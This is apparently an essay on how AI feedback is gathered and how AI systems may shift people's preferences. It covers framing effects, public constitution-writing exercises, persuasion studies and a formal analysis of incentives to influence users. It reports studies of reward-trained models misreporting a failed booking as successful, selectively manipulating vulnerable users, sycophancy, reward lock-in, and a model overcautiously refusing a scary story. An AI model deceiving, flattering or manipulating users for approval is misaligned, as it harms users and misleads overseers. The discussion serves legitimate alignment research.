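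The next step in the argument is that raters' preferences can't determine the settings, since asking raters about formats also requires a format. This step is less secure, because if raters asked for side-by-side comparison however the developer worded the question, their preference would settle it. If their answers to that question also vary, somebody else has to choose, and the choice can decide a close vote. A statistics office or a citizens' panel could choose instead of the AI company, but their choice would also favour one of the responses.

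### Attempts to hand the choice back

Designers can try to avoid the choice by randomising the frames. An even mixture of two frames favours the option with more stable supporters, as in the two-response example. Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that mixing two referendum wordings evenly pulls the average vote share towards a half, which matters when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 80 per cent of voters answer the same way under both wordings, and 70 per cent of those are in favour. These consistent supporters make up 56 per cent of all voters, and half of the remaining 20 per cent also vote in favour, so the proposal gets 66 per cent and just misses a two-thirds threshold. The designer also still decides which wordings to include.

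Counting only the people with stable answers avoids this dilution, and Goldin and Reck show how to do it when each person answers only once. In their example, 40 per cent of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck assume that the default does not change which outcome a customer prefers, and that customers' preferences are unrelated to the default they face, which random assignment guarantees. They also assume that anyone who would choose the same thing under both defaults prefers it, and that the default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

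Under these assumptions, the 40 per cent who opt in would also have stayed in, and the 35 per cent who opt out would also have stayed out. So 75 per cent of customers are stable, and 53 per cent of those (40 out of 75) are willing to share their data. The proportions are the same as in the 40-35-25 split among the 100 raters, but there a developer had to question people in both formats to find out who was stable. Here one format is enough, because everyone is assumed to move in the same direction.

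That assumption is doubtful for chatbot responses. Seeing two answers together might make one rater notice an omission in B and another notice a cold tone in A. Without the assumption, Goldin and Reck can conclude only that at least 53 per cent of the stable customers are willing to share. They also show that most people could prefer an option that loses in every frame. Suppose 20 raters always choose A, 30 always choose B, 25 choose A only in one format, and 25 choose A only in the other. A gets 45 of 100 votes in each format, but if A would serve all the unstable raters better, it is the better option for 70 people. If the unstable raters have no underlying preference, no such majority exists.

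Even stable answers may not reveal what people want. A rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy may do so in every format, and their answers would then count as stable.

Stable people may differ from everyone else, too. Goldin and Reck tested this on data from a large American health care and insurance firm, which began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. Enrolment was 49 per cent when employees had to opt in and 86 per cent when they had to opt out. About 63 per cent of employees were stable, and 78 per cent of those preferred to enrol. The implications for the whole workforce depend on the analyst's assumptions.

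| Assumption about how the default works and who is stable | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The default may push people in different directions | 35% to 100% |
| It pushes everyone it affects the same way | 49% to 86% |
| Same direction, and stable employees are at least as keen to enrol as the others | 49% to 78% |
| Same direction, and stable and unstable employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences on average | 75% |
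| Same direction, and within each such group people ignore the default only when enough is at stake for them | 69% |

Goldin and Reck suggest learning about the unstable group by changing something that affects how well people choose but not what they want, such as time pressure. They continue the privacy example with invented figures in which, under better conditions, 45 per cent opt in and 50 per cent stay in. That makes 95 per cent of customers stable, and only 47 per cent of those are willing to share. Three quarters of the newly stable customers wanted privacy, which turned a majority for sharing into a majority for privacy. A developer could try this by giving a random half of the raters twice as long. The method assumes that the extra time doesn't change what raters want, but it might lead some of them to revise their preferences.

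Each rater could also choose a format, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest. This gives raters some control, and someone who chose to compare responses side by side has less reason to complain about the format. But the designer still decides which formats to offer and which one appears if a rater doesn't choose. In the pension data, changing the default moved enrolment by 37 percentage points, so many raters would probably keep a preselected format.

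Developers could instead copy the situation in which people will use the AI system. Users usually see one response at a time, so ratings of single responses may predict their satisfaction better than comparisons do. But the company chose that format when it designed the chat window. Users' situations also vary, from a student in a hurry to a doctor checking every line, and someone has to decide which to copy. Some questions have no situation to copy, since people don't vote on a chatbot's rules as part of using it. Even if a method accurately predicts what will satisfy users, that doesn't show that their judgment should outweigh a better-informed rater's.

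### Unavoidable influence and acceptable influence

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about public policy. A cafeteria has to put its dishes in some order, and the order affects what people eat. They call such arrangements "choice architecture". Their definition of a nudge, quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), is any part of the architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Since some arrangement is inevitable, they recommend one that makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

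The point about inevitability applies directly to feedback interfaces, but the standard for choosing among arrangements is harder to apply. Sunstein (2024) acknowledges that the standard is ambiguous, and asks whether people's judgments before the nudge are the ones that count. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein measure mistakes against people's own "purified" preferences, although behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking to purify. If that is right, a developer can't defend a format by claiming that it brings out what raters really want. Feedback interfaces also differ from pension defaults in who is affected. An employee enrolled by default gains or loses from the plan personally, whereas a rater's answer affects other users, and the company asking the question may profit from one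 of the answers.

Some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that any influence is acceptable. Thaler and Sunstein don't draw that conclusion, since they want the influence to benefit the chooser. A developer might, however, slip into it by saying that every wording favours something, so its own wording is as good as any other.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch rejected this reasoning in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), in passages that Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they argue that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another," even if people would have been influenced just as strongly without a designer. They are less worried about measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without pushing people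 towards a particular option. Showing raters responses in random order or reminding them to check a factual claim would be similar, but a company that kept a wording because it produced the majority it wanted would be pushing raters towards the answer it prefers.

*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) defends intentional influence against the charge that it substitutes the designer's judgment for other people's. But that debate is about policies meant to help the people they influence. A company that steers a vote and then presents the result as the public's view has a weaker defence, because the purpose of the vote was to find out what other people think.

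Two companies might use the same wording, one because pilot participants found it clearest and the other because it gave the result the company wanted. The questionnaire alone wouldn't show each company's reason. Outsiders would also need to know what other wordings each company tried and why it rejected them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

AI companies have run at least two large exercises in which designers faced these choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the answers into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained a model on it.

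They recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted poor-quality submissions. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules, and could add their own only after voting on 30 rules or on all those available, so anyone who proposed a rule had already read other people's.

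The researchers also wrote 21 rules to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without starting rules, participants were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. Huang and colleagues think the starting rules probably made no material difference, since 275 rules remained after moderation and only the first voters were more likely to see the starting ones. But nine of the 21 appear almost word for word among the 75 final principles, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants also proposed similar rules about helpfulness and harm, so the starting rules may not have caused the overlap. The researchers could have tested this by giving a second group different starting rules.

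Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers removed those that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. Software used the votes to identify two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. The researchers scored each remaining statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority, but the multiplication protects the smaller group to some extent. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller would have about 83 per cent support overall, but it would score 0.57 and miss the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass.

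Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the cut-off to keep the 95 highest-scoring rules. They wanted to make the two models comparable and reduce the risk that training would fail. The median rule scored 0.70, only slightly below the cut-off, so a somewhat longer list would have included rules that scored lower than about half of the others.

The researchers also had to rewrite the rules as instructions for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This can turn a minimum standard into something the model tries to maximise. One principle was to choose the least scary response. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's rules refused, while the one trained on Anthropic's rules wrote it. Participants had voted on general rules without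 seeing examples of the behaviour that might follow. Some might have voted differently after reading both replies, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have shown examples.

### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI started from examples instead. In the exercise reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. They did not review the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In earlier pilot studies, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), about 1,000 people had reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules.

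OpenAI selected the prompts and generated three of the four responses to represent different realistic opinions, while the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. OpenAI then had another AI model rank the four responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI treats this as broad support for the Spec, but the figure depends on which prompts people saw and how the ranking model interpreted vague rules. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

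To turn people's rankings into proposed changes, OpenAI used both an automated method and a researcher who read the answers. The researcher inferred that people would want the system to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. Those risks are a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically, but choosing among the proposals makes OpenAI responsible for the final rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, and that it never checked the final proposals with participants.

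Both exercises left part of the work to staff. In Anthropic's, participants approved general rules, and the training process turned those rules into behaviour. In OpenAI's, participants judged particular behaviour, and staff and AI models turned their judgments into general rules. People's general principles and particular judgments don't always match, so the two methods could have produced different rules from the same population. Neither exercise included a comparable group asked in the other format. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment.

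### Answering for the choice

Designers can't avoid influencing the answers, but they can let other people examine how they did it. They can start by publishing all their questions, examples, screening rules, excluded items and abandoned versions, with reasons. Huang and colleagues published much of this, including their instructions, starting rules, screening questions, votes and code. OpenAI released its dataset. Outsiders can use such records to recount the answers with a different cut-off or voting rule, but not to learn how people would have answered a different question.

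To learn how much their way of asking affects the results, designers have to vary the question and report what changes. Huang and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive the results are to their methods, but leave this to future work. Participants in their exercise cast 38,252 votes, at most about 139 per rule on average. If half the voters had seen a second wording, each version of a rule would have received about 70 votes, and only differences of roughly 17 percentage points or more would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting smaller differences would have required more votes and been expensive. Designers could save money by concentrating on rules near the cut-off, where a smaller change could alter the outcome.

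Outside reviewers should help choose the alternative frames before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a company could test only wordings that it expects to produce the same result, then report that its findings are robust. The reviewers' choices won't be neutral either, but reviewers have less to gain from a particular winner, and other people can question their reasons. If a rule passes under one wording and fails under another, the company should publish both results and explain why it trained its model on one of them.

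## Evidence that AI systems change what people prefer

To find out whether using an AI system has changed the preferences of the people judging it, researchers have to compare them with similar people who didn't use it or who used a different one. Varying the wording of a question shows only how much the wording matters.

An AI system could affect later votes by persuading someone in a single conversation or by shifting people's views gradually over months of use. The effect could carry over to the next system if developers train it on feedback from people whose views the last one changed.

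Most studies of these effects measure beliefs, opinions or approval rather than preferences. They record, for example, how far someone agrees with a policy or whether a user gives a response a thumbs-up. Few record what a person would choose from the same options before and after using the system. These outcomes can change separately. Someone can come to believe that a policy would cut crime and still oppose it, and a chatbot's ratings can rise because it has become more flattering while its users' taste for flattery stays the same.

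### Persuasion in a single conversation

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds had a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side or the other. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. The researchers measured opinions only once, soon after the task.

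Newer models persuade more strongly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a non-political chat did, and elite competitive debaters raised it by about 8 points more. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

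The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This persuasion may not make people's later votes better informed, because inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

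Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months (median ten), and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

So about 85 per cent of the AI effect had disappeared. The remaining effect is small but probably real, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

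In a much smaller study, the changes did not fade over two weeks. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness about acts they had rated below 5. Ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. In the strict condition they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to those figures.

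Some of this movement could happen without persuasion, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. The control scenarios don't rule this out, because their average rating began at 5.4, near the middle of the scale, where a drift towards the middle would barely show. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis excludes this explanation, but the study had so few participants that the result needs repeating.

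An effect that fades within months may not matter to an election a year later, but it can still matter to AI training, because users click thumbs-up moments after reading a response, when any effect is probably strongest. The click stays in the dataset after the user's opinion has drifted back.

### Weeks and months of use

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment on repeated use with 1,364 Americans. Every other day, one group discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI that supported their views, another with a neutral AI, and a third with an AI that challenged them. A fourth group used no AI.

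Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one made people more inclined to ask it for advice. The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family and their willingness to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people. The shift towards AI appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick reaction to an agreeable chatbot than a gradual change. However, people felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version.

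Longer studies lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study adjusts statistically for the dropouts. However, it measures well-being rather than preferences, and its participants chose to use the service themselves.

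There is also evidence that people's views don't change much. Most PRISM participants still endorsed the statements about AI they had made two years earlier, even though many more of them now used chatbots daily.

The best-known experiments with null results come from social media, where algorithms have long chosen what people see. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave random groups of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including hostility towards the other party.

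Later experiments on X did find effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching people from a chronological to a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023 moved some of their political views in a conservative direction, while switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. People had apparently followed new accounts because of the ranking and kept following them afterwards. This may help explain the 2020 results, since turning an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo its earlier effects. In a ten-day experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that changing how much hostile partisan content people saw moved their feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

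These results make large, rapid changes from a feed alone seem unlikely. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which can answer a person's objections. The studies measured political attitudes, so they don't show whether what people wanted from the platform changed.

### Training on approval

A system trained on people's approval could learn to influence those people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. When users were considering doing something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead tended to rate the model better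 afterwards.

When only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with the rest. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others. Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided how those users would respond, so the experiments show what this kind of training can reward but not that any real person changed.

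The clearest real case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, partly because users in small trials liked it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

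OpenAI had in effect held a vote, and the sycophantic model had won. But the users may have liked agreeable answers from the start, and the model may have been trained to give them without changing what anyone preferred. The results of Ibrahim and colleagues are consistent with this. In a separate experiment, 500 people talked to all three kinds of AI, without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. It would have won a plurality vote with a majority, after only a few short conversations.

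### When changed people train the next system

A feedback loop also requires that the people a system has changed supply data for its successor. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop could fix a population's beliefs in place. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy observations of it. The AI system learns from everyone's current beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's answer a weight λ₂. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

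Each round trip, from people to the AI system and back, multiplies the influence of an old belief by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this multiplier is below 1, old errors fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, the multiplier is 0.25 when both weights are 0.05 and 4 when both are 0.2.

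Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight as a group grows, so tiny weights may not be enough for lock-in even with millions of users. If the AI system gave all its users together only as much weight as one person's view, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier would be λ₂ alone. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. The result therefore depends on weights that nobody has measured. The model also concerns beliefs about a fact. Matters of taste have no true value for people to miss, although early opinions could still crowd out later ones.

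Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a language model and had them consult an AI authority that summarised their own views. Opinions converged towards one extreme on all four topics. They also measured the variety of ideas in real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from one year. On questions of morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In the main analysis, the trend also turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

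This is weak evidence of a loop, and Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage. They don't know why the drops occurred. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. People might also bring different tasks to a new model without changing their views. Direct evidence would require randomly assigning people to different systems, training successors on each group's feedback, and comparing the results.

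### Choices before and after using AI

A few studies come closer to measuring preferences. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so the choice involved real money. A conversation with an AI model raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

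A chatbot can affect the values people bring to a decision even when it isn't set up to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, the chatbot users gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, the difference had almost disappeared. This looks more like a constructed preference than a lasting change in what people value.

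*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI model or another participant, then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI model said they would choose AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

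Most of that gap seems to come from a change among the people assigned to talk to a person. The share of them who wanted AI fell from about 62 to 45.5 per cent. Among those assigned to the AI model, about 68 per cent had wanted AI beforehand, so their preference barely changed. The questions asked before and after differed slightly, so these comparisons are rough. People who talked to a stranger also found strangers much less judgmental than they had expected. Much of the change in preference may therefore have come from learning what the options were like.

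The same paper reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT about assigned topics for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, they answered one question about whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues and another about whether they would choose a human.

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
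| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Every participant used ChatGPT, so the overall rise in willingness to confide in AI could have other causes, but those causes less easily explain the differences between topics. Willingness rose mainly among people whose conversations could turn personal. Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, though this is only a correlation.

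The trial has weaknesses. The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. At the start, the groups differed by up to 11 points in their willingness to choose AI, which is more than random assignment usually produces in groups of a few hundred. Dropouts may explain the gap. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. They didn't observe whom people actually confided in, and they stopped measuring at the end of the 28 days.

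The trial is still reasonable evidence that a month of use can change people's preferences, as measured by which of the same two options they say they would choose. The change was about 10 points when conversations could turn personal, and the question was about AI. Shi and colleagues can't say how long the change lasts. None of these studies asked people to rank the same chatbot responses before and after months of use, so nobody knows how much such changes would alter the rankings that a voting rule counts.

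## What an AI is rewarded for when it can change preferences

Experiments can measure how much AI systems change people's preferences. Whether a system earns more reward by changing them depends on its training, especially on whose judgment the developer uses to score its behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this question mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

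In their first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

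### A model in which the person can change

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The best policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the highest expected total score over a number of steps, called the planning horizon.

In the dynamic-reward version (DR-MDP), the person who supplies the scores can change. Carroll and colleagues write the model as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of possible situations and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of mental states the person could be in, and each state θ covers anything that affects how they judge the system, including preferences, beliefs and moods. T gives the probability of each next situation and mental state, given the current ones and the action. R_θ is the reward function of the person in state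 θ. The same action in the same situation can therefore get one score from Alice in January and another in June. We can call each θ a "self".

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every self the person could come to have. A training objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it makes the person's selves develop differently than they would under π_noop, the policy of always doing nothing. In symbols, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop) for every best policy π.

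Under the second definition, the incentive exists if the highest-scoring behaviour changes people, even as an unintended side effect. The change may be welcome, since people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot partly because they want to change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. Each version of Bob scores the two actions as follows.

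| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob judges every step by his own preferences, including steps at which he would be the other version. Over three steps, ordinary Bob gives 30 points to a system that always does nothing and −300 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theorist gives −300 to the first system and 300 to the second. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

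The developer could let Bob score each step by the preferences he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and write it as the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps, where θₜ is Bob's self at step t. Ordinary Bob scores the first act of influence at −100, and the influenced Bob scores each later one at 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system never influences Bob | Total if it always does |
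|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, the best policy always influences the person. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks are trained on an objective close to this one, because people click on what they want at that moment.

The example shows that an objective can reward this behaviour, but because the scores are invented, it doesn't show how often real objectives do. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If ordinary Bob had scored the first act of influence at −1,000, influence would still score higher overall from the thirteenth step.

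### Scoring everything by the first self

An obvious fix is to score every step using Bob's initial preferences, so that the system gains nothing by making him easier to please. If Bob starts out ordinary, this works, and the best policy is to leave him alone.

Suppose a user, Bob, is already a conspiracy theorist when an AI system's developer learns his preferences. The policy that earns the system the most reward is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his ordinary state and objected, the system would ignore the objection and work to change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting Bob's preferences again every few months may not free him, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a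 user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them without it.

A system rewarded according to a person's initial preferences can also gain by turning that person into someone who dislikes the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even at the cost of his happiness. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to hate it and score every further step at −10. Poetry still scores highly under his initial preferences, so the policy that earns the most reward is to push him into it and keep him there.

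### Why a shorter planning horizon is no cure

If the reward for influence comes later, a developer might try to remove the incentive by having the system plan only a few steps ahead. This prevents some kinds of influence, because a system that plans three steps ahead can't discover a strategy that takes ten. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for the later reward to make up for what the system loses by influencing someone, which is why a system planning two steps ahead doesn't try to influence Bob.

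Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the second point. They consider a person whose preferences can change once, irreversibly, in a world without chance events. If the average real-time reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the time horizon is long enough.

Short horizons also have a drawback, because the system ignores the later harm its influence does. A system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait to get an immediate click, even though clickbait leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. Looking further ahead gives the system a reason to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let the system discover how to make people addicted, so the developer could replace one kind of influence with another.

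As the horizon lengthens, the best policy can switch to influencing preferences and then back again. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and not worthwhile with two to five. It is the best choice with six to 15 steps, but not with 16 or more. A developer who tested only horizons of three and 20 steps would miss the incentive to influence preferences that exists between them.

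It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose it picks one video at a time but scores each by how long it predicts the user will stay on the site. If the developer repeatedly deploys the system and retrains its predictions on the results, its choices can approach those of a system that plans the whole session. Prediction errors and changing audiences may weaken this effect.

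### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

If changing the horizon doesn't remove the problem, developers have to decide which of a person's selves should judge the AI's behavior. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, including two of their own, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards producing selves who give higher scores |
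| Final reward | The self at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier selves, so influence pays if the last self approves |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Gives no credit for making later selves easier to please | Locks people in, and can still change them for the worse |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still cause harmful influence |
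| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, while the system may not alter how selves develop | Rules out influence | Rules out helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current self, one step at a time | Stops the system planning to change later selves | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer considers the right one | Works well if the developer chooses well | Depends on a contestable choice, and can lead the person away from that self |
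| ParetoUD | Every self the person could come to have | Leaves no self worse off, in expectation, than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

An objective's performance in one example is a poor guide to its performance in another. When Bob starts out ordinary, an AI optimizing initial, natural shifts or myopic reward leaves him alone, while one optimizing real-time reward turns him into a conspiracy theorist. With Derek, an AI optimizing any of the first three pushes him into poetry, while one optimizing real-time reward leaves him alone unless the horizon is very short. Under constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, the AI avoids the harmful influence in both cases, but only by doing nothing.

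Final reward is the worst of the eight for Bob, because even a one-step horizon doesn't protect him. If the system shows him the theories, he is already a conspiracy theorist when he judges that step, and he gives it 100. If the system does nothing, he keeps his original preferences and gives that step 10. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward. A rater judges a response after reading it, so any flattery or false confidence in the text has already had its effect.

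The comparison with RLHF is loose, as they acknowledge. It treats each piece of generated text as a step that might change the rater. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks like myopic reward instead. The rater is also often not the person who will use the system. In that case the direct incentive is to influence raters, and any effect on users depends on whether what persuades raters also persuades users.

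A formula based only on the scores cannot settle the matter. Suppose Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so the formula must treat the two cases alike, but many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case.

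### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow helpful influence without deciding which self is right. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if every self the person could become expects it to be at least as good as inaction: EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, where EU_θ is the expected total score by self θ's standards. Among the policies that pass this test, the developer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

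This permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to become either. Undecided Taylor would be equally happy with either career. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but all three versions of Taylor agree that remaining undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

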